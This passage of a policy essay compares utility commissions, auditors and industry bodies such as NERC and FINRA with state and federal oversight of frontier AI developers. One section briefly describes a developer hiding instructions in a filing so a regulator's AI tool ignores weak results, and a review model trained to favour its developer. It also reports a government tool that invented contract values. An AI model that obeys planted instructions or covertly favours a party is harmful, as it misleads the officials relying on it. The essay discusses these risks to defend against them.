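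Yardstick comparisons have the same weaknesses when applied to AI. With only a handful of frontier developers, one odd result can shift the average a lot. Their models also differ in ways that a score can miss. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one runs only on its developer's servers while anyone can download the other and strip out its safeguards. Developers could also collude by all favoring easy tests or little effort in elicitation. Officials can largely prevent that by choosing and running the tests themselves, which takes skilled staff.

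The most serious problem is that a yardstick measures only relative performance. This is an advantage when regulating prices, because if fuel becomes more expensive for every company, the average rises and the regulator doesn't punish anyone for bad luck. But if, in the same year, every new model becomes able to help a novice grow a virus, their ranking may not change. Officials would therefore also need to set a fixed level of ability above which any model requires stricter safeguards, regardless of how its rivals score.

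## Staff: numbers, skills, pay and who funds them

Common tests on frontier models work only if officials can design them and recognise an odd result. Regulators also need skilled staff to read the data they receive from broad requests and to notice when a company's evidence is weak.

### Who works at a commission

A commission employs accountants and engineers to check filings, economists to estimate the return that shareholders need, and lawyers to draft data requests and cross-examine witnesses. New problems can require other skills. *A Guide for Public Utility Commissions*, which O'Quinn wrote for the commissioners' national association, lists wildfire science and weather modelling among the skills Oregon's commission needs to judge fire-protection plans. The guide advises that, before advertising a job, commissions write down the tasks they need done. An AI office's list might include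 rerunning a developer's virology test and judging whether the testers tried hard enough.

Many commissions separate trial staff, who argue a case as a party, from advisory staff, who help the commissioners weigh the evidence and draft the order. A trial staff witness who recommends a 6 percent return cannot also advise the commissioners on it privately, because the company would have no chance to reply.

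Separating the two roles is fair to the company, but it requires more staff. A commission with two experts on fuel contracts can assign one to each role, but a commission with only one must leave a role empty or hire a consultant. Some states put the investigators in a separate agency, as South Carolina does with its Office of Regulatory Staff.

### Headcount, skill and continuity

Mitnick's article *8,126 Staff*, in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, counted 8,126 employees at the 51 utility commissions of the states and the District of Columbia. The count probably dates from about 2017, since the article mentions a Puerto Rican energy commission that the island reorganised in 2018. The average commission had 159 employees, while California's had 940 and Rhode Island's had 10.

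These totals are a poor guide to how closely a state examines its utilities. Rhode Island, Utah and Vermont had the three smallest staffs, but each has a separate agency that investigates utilities and argues cases. Oklahoma had the fifth-largest staff, with 435 employees, but its commission also regulates oil and gas wells. In August 2025, its public utilities division was short of at least four people and expected about 11 cases at once, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission*. A new state law had also cut the schedule for some cases from 240 days to 180, so the division would need a third more staff to do the same work on those cases in that time.

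A commission can have enough people and still lack a particular skill. The Public Utility Commission of Texas grew from an average of 244 employees in fiscal 2024 to 268 in 2025, and its turnover fell from 9.4 to 7.8 percent. It recruited experienced engineers but struggled to find experienced lawyers, whom private employers also want. It has been replacing senior lawyers with beginners, whom it trains on the job.

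Pay is part of the problem. Maryland's commission had 33 vacancies at the end of 2024. In its *Response to Department of Legislative Services Budget Analysis* (2025), it told legislators that it could offer a chief engineer at most $176,552, while similar jobs elsewhere paid well over $200,000 on average. Several candidates had turned the job down within a year. A non-managerial staff lawyer could earn at most $136,003, but could earn at least $20,000 more at the federal energy commission or the District of Columbia's utility commission. So the commission was losing people to other regulators as well as to utilities and consulting firms.

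A commission can replace a single employee more easily than it can replace continuity. John Howard, a former chair of New York's commission, said that when experienced staff leave, the commission loses the memory of how it handled the same issue "three rate cases ago". In Texas, the average employee has been at the agency for 5.7 years. If a company files a rate case every three years, that employee has seen about two of its cases, while the company's own rate manager may have worked on all of them.

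### What happens when there are too few people

New York's Department of Public Service, which staffs the commission, had 462 full-time employees in January 2023, down from more than 700 in the 1990s. *New York's Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (Kinniburgh, 2024) reports that major rate cases used to take the intended 11 months but have averaged 16 since the pandemic and the state's 2019 climate law. In one case that ran six months late, customers' rates rose more steeply at first so that the companies could recover the revenue they had missed.

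The consequences include limits on what the department can check. Pandemic aid for customers in debt took nearly a year to arrive, and staff blamed the utilities' accounting errors. The head of the audit department said it lacked the resources to audit the utilities' data in detail. In another case, a climate group raised thousands of dollars for an independent review of a heating and cooling network that National Grid had proposed in Brooklyn. The department then told the company to revise the plan significantly.

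The department says its staffing has been sufficient for its core mission, and the drop in staff can't explain the whole delay. Over the same decade, the number of parties joining rate cases nearly doubled and public comments increased more than tenfold. Most evidence about commissions similarly shows that cases slowed while staff were scarce, but doesn't separate the effects of the shortage from those of other changes.

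Bank supervision offers a cleaner test of whether losing staff matters. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors stayed behind. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared lenders in that district with similar lenders elsewhere. The district's lenders grew faster, took more risks and failed more often. Because the office didn't move in response to the lenders' condition, this is fairly strong evidence that the loss of supervision caused the difference. The study can't separate the effect of having fewer supervisors from the effect of losing experienced ones. The result also may not carry over fully to utilities, because savings and loans could take on risk much faster than a power company can.

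### Making the companies pay

Legislatures often give regulators more work without more people. New York's legislature did this with several climate and debt-relief programmes. Kevin Parker, the chair of the state Senate's energy committee, admitted that legislators writing bills don't ask whether the department has enough staff. In its *FY 18 Annual Report* (2018), New Mexico's commission asked for enough money to cut its vacancy rate to 5 percent and hire specialised accountants, lawyers, economists and engineers.

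One remedy is to fund the regulator through an assessment, a charge on the companies it regulates. The League of Women Voters of New Mexico cites two economists, Larry Blank and Doug Gegax, who recommended that the state's commission move from the general fund to assessments to make it more stable and independent. A commission that relies on the general fund competes with schools and hospitals for money each year, and may lose staff in a recession even though the companies it regulates file just as many cases.

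States commonly divide a commission's costs among the companies it regulates according to each company's revenue within the state. Customers usually end up paying, because the charge counts as an operating cost when the commission sets prices. The amount on each bill is small, since so many customers share it. *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the utility spending that commissions oversee at $200 billion a year. Divided by Mitnick's older headcount, that is roughly $25 million per commission employee.

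Politicians still have power over a regulator funded by an assessment on the companies it oversees. New York's utilities fund the Department of Public Service this way, but the governor and legislature decide how much it may spend. Governor Andrew Cuomo's hiring freeze during the pandemic also covered the department. Companies can lobby legislators to keep the charge low, but they have little direct leverage as long as the law sets the formula and makes payment compulsory. They would have far more if they could negotiate the amount each year or choose a different regulator.

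New York's RAISE Act applies the same device to AI. Under the New York General Business Law, the Department of Financial Services will charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer that doesn't pay on time faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes. The section doesn't define "pro rata", and the choice of formula matters a good deal. Suppose the costs are $10 million a year and five developers must share them:

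| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $2 million | $6 million |
| B | $25 billion | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| C | $10 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| D | $4.4 billion | $2 million | $440,000 |
| E | $600 million | $2 million | $60,000 |

Equal shares would take a third of one percent of E's revenue and almost none of A's. Shares based on revenue would cost each developer 0.01 percent of its revenue, but A would then supply 60 percent of the budget. If A stopped operating in New York, the other developers' bills would rise to two and a half times their previous level. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so the department may be able to set the formula itself.

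A greater limit is that developers pay only for administering the law's duties, which are mostly publishing and reporting. If the office wanted to build a laboratory and test models itself, a developer could argue that it need not pay because the law doesn't require such tests. A legislature that wants developers to fund testing should make testing one of the office's duties.

### How many people oversee frontier AI

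DIGIT, the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office, will administer New York's law. Speaking as acting head of the Department of Financial Services, Asrow (2026) told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that DIGIT would be a stand-alone office with the department's support. Spangler reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire, announced on 21 September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

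A lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that must write rules and collect filings, but the office will need other staff to judge an elicitation log. Its parent department has built a specialist team before. Asrow testified to tripling the department's staff who regulate virtual currency companies.

DIGIT will have some help with enforcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a new unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical support to other investigations. The unit will also handle online scams, consumer privacy, and laws on chatbots and intimate images, so it will have to divide its attention between these and frontier safety.

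DIGIT's duties may soon grow. A bill introduced in October would let it limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research, and would require developers to report quarterly on how much of their research AI performs (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Officials would have to decide whether a limit reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which is far harder than checking that a report arrived.

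National bodies started with more resources. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them promote AI research and industry instead of examining models. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. StateScoop reports that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the center, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency agencies that mainly respond to disasters.

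Pay is a much bigger obstacle in AI than in electricity. An experienced engineer at a frontier developer can earn about $1 million a year, often largely in shares, while most federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000. Maryland lost candidates for chief engineer when its best offer was perhaps 15 or 20 percent too low. An AI office may offer only a fifth of what its candidates could earn elsewhere.

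Some people take the lower salary anyway. Britain's institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It could offer staff early access to unreleased models and the chance to publish their research. An office that receives only quarterly summaries will find it harder to attract such people.

An assessment can raise enough money for market salaries, but the office also needs permission to pay them. Maryland's commission has some freedom to set salaries, but each job still has a grade with a maximum salary. Congress has exempted several federal financial regulators from the ordinary pay scale so that they can compete with banks for staff. A state that charges developers for oversight but keeps its usual salary grades would still have trouble filling the jobs.

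### Sharing and borrowing experts

California, New York and Illinois will receive similar documents from mostly the same developers. Suppose each state can afford four specialists, one each in virology, cybersecurity, elicitation and interpretability. If New York's virologist resigns, the state has nobody who can assess a virus test. If the states pool their twelve specialists, they have three in each field, and when one resigns, the other two can continue the work while the states hire a replacement.

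Utility commissions already share some work. Maryland's commission belongs to an organisation through which states press their views on PJM, the company that runs the power grid across much of the eastern United States. FAS proposes a modelling hub at a national laboratory that any commission could use to check a utility's proposal at little or no cost. An AI hub could similarly run one set of tests for all three states, and each would then apply its own law to the results. The states would have to agree on which requests come first and who may see the confidential evidence.

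Secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another for a fixed period, are quicker to arrange. An AI office could borrow a virologist from a university or a security expert from another agency. FAS also recommends fellowships to bring people into commissions. These arrangements provide skill but little continuity, since a fellow who spends a year learning how one developer tests its models takes that knowledge away when the fellowship ends. Borrowing an engineer from a developer would be riskier, because the engineer would soon return to work there.

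### Continuous supervision of a few companies

Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could afford to have the same officials follow one developer all year, rather than wait for a filing or an accident. They would read the developer's regular reports, meet its managers, and look closely at one subject at a time. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all.

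Such a team learns what is normal for its company. It might know that a developer usually spends three weeks on elicitation, and ask why the latest model got only four days. It could also ask how employees are using an unreleased model. A review tied to releases would miss months of that internal use. Rate cases have the same weakness. The company decides when to file, and the staff may have moved to another utility's case by the time something changes.

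The best evidence for this approach again comes from banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size in districts where others were larger. The first group got more attention from supervisors, made safer loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. But bank supervisors have agreed-upon ways to measure capital and bad loans, while AI supervisors have nothing comparable for many of the dangers they worry about.

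Closer supervision also does little good if supervisors don't act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. Staff who spend years with one company may also come to share its view of what is reasonable. Rotating some of them every few years reduces that risk, but the team then loses some of the knowledge that justified creating it.

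Supervising five developers with teams of six would take 30 people. At $250,000 each for salary and other costs, they would cost $7.5 million a year. Even at $1 million each, the total would be $30 million, or 0.03 percent of the combined revenue of the five developers in the table. Developers can easily afford to fund this supervision, but finding 30 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer would be much harder.

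### AI tools for reading filings

AI could help a small staff read large numbers of documents. When SCE&G handed over 1.4 million pages, a tool that found every mention of a completion date would have saved months of work. The University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center offers regulators ChatPURC, an assistant built on ChatGPT that answers questions about regulation using a library of nearly 2,000 research papers. It helps an analyst find out how other commissions treated a type of cost, but finding a mistake in a company's accounts is a different task. New York's Department of Financial Services adopted its first policy on using AI at the end of 2025. According to Asrow, the policy allows staff to use approved tools in supervision, research and investigations.

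AI tools can make mistakes when they review documents for a government agency. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used one to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had worked from outdated versions of some contracts, read only the first 10,000 characters (about five pages) of others, and invented some of their values. A utility's rate filing can run to thousands of pages. Current models can read far more at once, but a tool can still be given the wrong version of a document, and staff may trust its answer because they have no time to check it.

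A commission could test a tool on old rate cases, where it already knows which errors the parties found. Suppose a 10,000-page filing contains 20 known errors, and the tool finds 16 of them but also raises 200 false alarms. Checking the 216 flagged passages at half an hour each would take 108 hours, while reading the whole filing at three minutes a page would take 500 hours. The tool would save most of that time, but somebody would still have to look for the four errors it missed.

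AI regulators have a further problem, because the best tool may come from a company they oversee. If an official uses a developer's model to review that developer's safety report, the developer could have trained the model to be lenient towards the company's arguments. Even an honest developer might have used the same model to help write the report, and the model may then overlook its own mistakes. Using a rival's model avoids that conflict but may mean sending the developer's secrets to the rival's servers.

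The office could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. This keeps the documents private and prevents a developer from changing the tool during a review, though the model may be less capable than the ones being examined. For documents that aren't secret, staff could give the same report to models from two competing developers and look first at the passages where the models' answers differ. Both models might miss the same error, so staff should also put known mistakes into test documents and count how many each model catches.

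Companies will also learn that regulators use software to review their filings. A developer could phrase a report to suit the tool, or hide instructions in the file for the model to ignore a weak result. Staff can strip out hidden text before running the model, but persuasive wording is harder to remove. A person should therefore read the most important sections, even if the tool found nothing wrong in them.

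## Outside auditors, monitors and industry-run bodies

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists can bring in an outside expert for a particular job. How much this helps depends on who chooses the expert, who pays, who sees the full report, and who must act on it.

New York gives its utility commission control over management audits. Section 66(19) of the state's Public Service Law (Justia, *2019 New York Laws*, 2019) provides for these audits, which examine how well managers run the company as a whole, whereas a rate case examines one request for higher prices. The commission must audit the larger gas and electric companies at least once every five years, looking at how they plan construction and how efficiently they operate. It may use its own staff or select an outside firm. If it selects a firm, it can make the company sign a contract to pay the auditors, but they still "work for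 and under the direction of the commission", so the company can't dismiss them.

Within 30 days of the audit, the company must file a plan for carrying out the recommendations. The commission can require changes to the plan, which becomes enforceable once the commission approves it. The commission must also check compliance the next time the company asks for a major rate increase, when the company has most reason to cooperate.

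However, the process is slow. The commission began an audit of two sister companies, NYSEG and Rochester Gas and Electric, in 2016 and issued the final report, with 81 recommendations, in early 2019. The commission says the companies finished carrying them out in March 2023, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023). By then customers were complaining about late and incorrect bills, and the commission was about to audit the companies again. A bill that died in committee would have made the audits yearly and required auditors to verify independently what the company told them, according to LegiScan's *NY S01266* (2019).

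### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In most industries, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by finding too many problems. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which involved factories, mostly textile plants, rather than utilities.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

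*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the board. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to follow the new rules. They assigned each chosen plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

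Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

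Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The average is sensitive to a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations.

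The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The repeat measurements probably mattered too. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance that all ten escape is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent.

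Gujarat's board adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits a particular plant (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

Illinois's new AI audits resemble Gujarat's old system because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have worked with specialists in frontier AI safety. These rules prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following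 year. Since only a handful of developers will need an audit, an auditor can't easily replace a client it loses.

The companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would go a little further by having the federal government license and oversee the organisations that developers hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Officials could then remove an auditor that did bad work, but only if they found out about it. Gujarat's auditors also needed certification, which they had to renew every two years.

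*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make competition between overseers central. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could opt in to oversight by one of them in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so different methods should compete. That is a reasonable argument for experimenting, but developers may favour the most lenient body, as Gujarat's plants seem to have done. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards. The Gujarat results suggest that these safeguards should include an independent re-check of each body's work.

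With a pooled fund, developers would no longer choose their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none stayed with one developer for too long.

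This would give AI a version of Gujarat's central payment and outside selection. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assessors could stop paying. A state could instead make payment compulsory. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of administering its AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If the law were amended, the same charge could pay for auditors chosen by the state.

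A fund should also set aside money for re-checks, in which a second team could rerun a random fifth of each assessor's tests. In Gujarat, both teams sampled the same pollutants in the same way, so a large difference between their results was suspicious. Two teams testing an AI model can honestly get different results because one tried harder to draw out the model's capabilities. A re-check would therefore have to use the first team's prompts, tools and number of attempts, and a separate trial would have to test whether more effort reveals further capabilities.

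### Who sees the full report

South Carolina's regulators missed Bechtel's warnings about the V.C. Summer reactors because the reactors' owners had commissioned the report and kept it to themselves. New York's utility commission avoids that problem because the auditors work for the commission.

In Illinois, the auditor will see much more than the state does. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, the methods of the audit and any conflicts of interest.

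The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the same redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper finds nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The text isn't entirely consistent on this. It exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes. Developers must also keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would first need a reason to sue, and the redactions may hide that reason. If an auditor finds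 that thieves could copy a model's weights, for example, the developer can black out the details on security grounds.

Illinois could let a few vetted officials read the full report at the developer's office, under the conditions the auditor already accepts. This would keep such details off the internet while letting the people who enforce the law see them.

The public learns even less under the accord. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, none of which is to give an audit report to the government or the public.

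### Who must act on the report

A regulator can choose its own expert, read everything the expert writes, and still decide to carry on as before. Georgia's commission had an independent monitor at Plant Vogtle for well over a decade while the cost of the two new reactors kept growing.

The monitor was William Jacobs, a nuclear engineer. Jacobs testified that the job was to help the commission's staff oversee the project and to tell the commission about significant problems or changes in its cost and schedule. The commission reviewed the project every six months, and Jacobs testified regularly in those reviews.

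The warnings started early. In late 2011 Georgia Power reported a five-month delay, which it attributed to federal design approval and licensing. That December, Jacobs indicated that the problems went deeper and that some had persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them. This account comes from *Electric customers beware* (2011) by NC WARN, which campaigned against the project and complained that the company had blacked out much of the public version of the testimony. By June 2012 Georgia Power's parent company had admitted to a delay of seven and a half months, while Jacobs estimated at least twelve, according to *Persistent and new problems at Vogtle nuclear project* (Warren, 2012). Jacobs also predicted that the company would exceed its $6.1 billion budget, though it had not asked for an increase at the time (GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster).

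Commission staff had already tried to back warnings like these with a financial incentive. Skaggs recalled in later testimony that staff proposed a risk-sharing mechanism for the project in 2011 and that Georgia Power opposed it.

The main decision came in December 2017, after Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the end of the South Carolina project, which used the same reactor design. Georgia Power wanted to finish. Its share of the cost had reached $10.4 billion including financing, and the American Nuclear Society put the whole project at more than $25 billion. The commission's chairman, Stan Wise, said it was "not going to make a decision to discontinue" (quoted in POWER's *Georgia PSC Chair*).

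On 21 December the commissioners voted unanimously to let construction continue. Two days earlier their staff had blamed Georgia Power for poor oversight from the start and called its economic analysis flawed, POWER reported. Staff had recommended that the commission treat no more than $8.3 billion as a reasonable cost. They wanted the project cancelled if the commissioners didn't accept their recommendations (American Nuclear Society).

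The commissioners did impose conditions, including a lower return for the company on the project and bill credits of $75. The conditions would reduce what the company could collect over the construction and operation of the plant by a total of $1.7 billion, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Continued Construction of Nuclear Power Plant Vogtle* (2017).

The delays continued, and a year later staff and independent analysts said the situation was so serious that the commission needed another outside consultant (Ondieki (2018), in *PSC staff concerned more project delays ahead for Vogtle nuclear plant*). As the November 2021 deadline for the first reactor approached, monitors testified that they couldn't forecast a completion date. Managers were concentrating on prominent milestones and postponing other critical work, according to ENR's *Monitoring Groups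 Question Schedule of Plant Vogtle Nuclear Project*.

In June 2021 Don Grace, who had been testifying as a second monitor, warned that construction could cost up to $2.4 billion more than the latest agreed amount (Egan (2021), in *Georgia PSC Staff*). Monitors also found thousands of incomplete inspection records. One monitor estimated that the backlog had delayed construction by several months and added about $500 million to its cost, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

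The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion in all. In December 2023 the commission let Georgia Power charge customers for about $7.6 billion of its roughly $10.2 billion in construction costs.

Georgia's commissioners can't claim that nobody told them, as South Carolina's could. The monitors also gave staff the evidence to argue for tougher terms, and shareholders bore part of the cost overrun. Finishing the reactors wasn't necessarily a mistake either. By 2017 the owners had spent billions that they couldn't recover by stopping, and Georgia got two working reactors. But the case for finishing gets stronger each year a regulator waits, because more of the money has already been spent.

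The commission could have decided in advance, for example, that if the monitor's forecast rose by 20 percent, the company would have to prove again that finishing was worthwhile before charging customers more. An AI regulator would have a similar reason to tie an auditor's findings to a decision made before release, when customers don't yet depend on the model.

Illinois makes no such connection. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them or reply. According to Levi and colleagues, only the attorney general can enforce the law, through a civil lawsuit. The law requires a developer to comply with its own safety framework, though, so an audit that finds a breach could help the attorney general win a case.

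*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether a developer kept its own promises, and that some developers promise very little. The audit doesn't test whether the developer's framework is any good. One framework says that the company "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had failed to do this, because "may" doesn't commit it to anything. A developer that expects strict audits has some reason to word more of its framework this loosely.

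Trade groups opposed the audit requirement as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the audit's modest scope avoids much of this difficulty, and that companies have until 2028 to prepare. That answer is fair because an auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But the modest scope also means that Illinois will learn little about whether those were the right tests. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the law after months of negotiation.

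As Stan observes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the board committees could hold their first compliance reviews in January without a completed audit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York management audit | Commission | Company | Commission | Company, under an enforceable plan |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Plant and pollution board | Nobody automatically; board may penalise the plant |
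| Illinois AI audit | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor | Nobody automatically; attorney general may sue |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | No published commitment | Board committee reviews compliance, voluntarily |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Left open | Left open |

### An industry-run body under a public supervisor

An industry can also create a permanent body to write and enforce its rules. Electric utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout in November 1965 left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. NERC's rules were voluntary for almost four decades.

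On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility hadn't trimmed. Its alarm software had failed, so operators didn't notice in time, and the fault spread until about 50 million people lost power. Investigators found that the utility had broken several of the industry's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress provided for compulsory standards supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the first took effect in 2007.

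Teams made up largely of industry experts draft each standard. Utilities, large customers and other interested groups then vote on it, and NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, submits it to FERC. FERC can approve the standard or send it back, but can't rewrite it. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

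NERC and its regional partners inspect companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review. They raise money through a charge based on electricity use, and FERC approves their budgets.

NERC has moved much faster when FERC has set it a deadline. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules on physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

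NERC's response to cold weather was far slower. In February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down power plants in Texas. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment better, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. Ten years later, plants froze again, more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards began to take effect in 2023. Companies had known for a decade what to do, but most of the people who vote on NERC's standards would have had to pay for a compulsory standard or comply with it.

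In NERC's favour, North America hasn't had another cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003. Compulsory standards are probably part of the reason, though utilities have also bought better monitoring equipment since then.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Most of the 2026 proposals for an AI body of this kind are modelled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The idea spread quickly, according to Thomas, who proposed an AI version in April. Google adopted it in June, and Demis Hassabis called for such a body in July, hoping to have it running before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The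 September accord relies on auditors that the companies choose themselves.

Thomas's design would bind every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The body's staff would examine developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only for internal use. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to a government supervisor and finally to a federal court.

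The supervisor, which Thomas would build from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would approve all the rules. It could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. FERC has no equivalent power over NERC, and the decade lost on cold weather shows why an AI supervisor would want that power. Thomas would fund the body by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so that no single developer could threaten the budget.

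The main argument for a private body is that it could hire people a government agency can't. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn as much as an AI engineer. Industry experts could also draft rules faster than officials. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but couldn't remove the board of a private non-profit that way.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says it never has. It is true that Congress has never given such an agency all of them together. Even the financial regulators with their own pay scales can't match AI developers' salaries, so pay remains the strongest part of the case.

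The usual objection is capture, a regulator's tendency to serve the industry it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Many of those securities were far riskier than their ratings suggested, and the agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public governors a majority on its board, currently 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues report continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities.

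Thomas would also give independent governors a majority, and expects competition between developers to help, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and at least one will usually want it enforced against its rivals. This is plausible for a rule that burdens one company's product, but much less so for a rule that would cost every developer money, such as a minimum number of hours spent on elicitation. All of them would save money by keeping the minimum low, so no rival would have a reason to complain.

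Thomas's process for appointing the independent governors is another weakness. A candidate would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry's governors. Thomas wants board members whom developers respect, but this rule would let developers block anyone they expected to be strict. The supervisor could veto a weak candidate, but it couldn't override the industry's rejection of a strong one.

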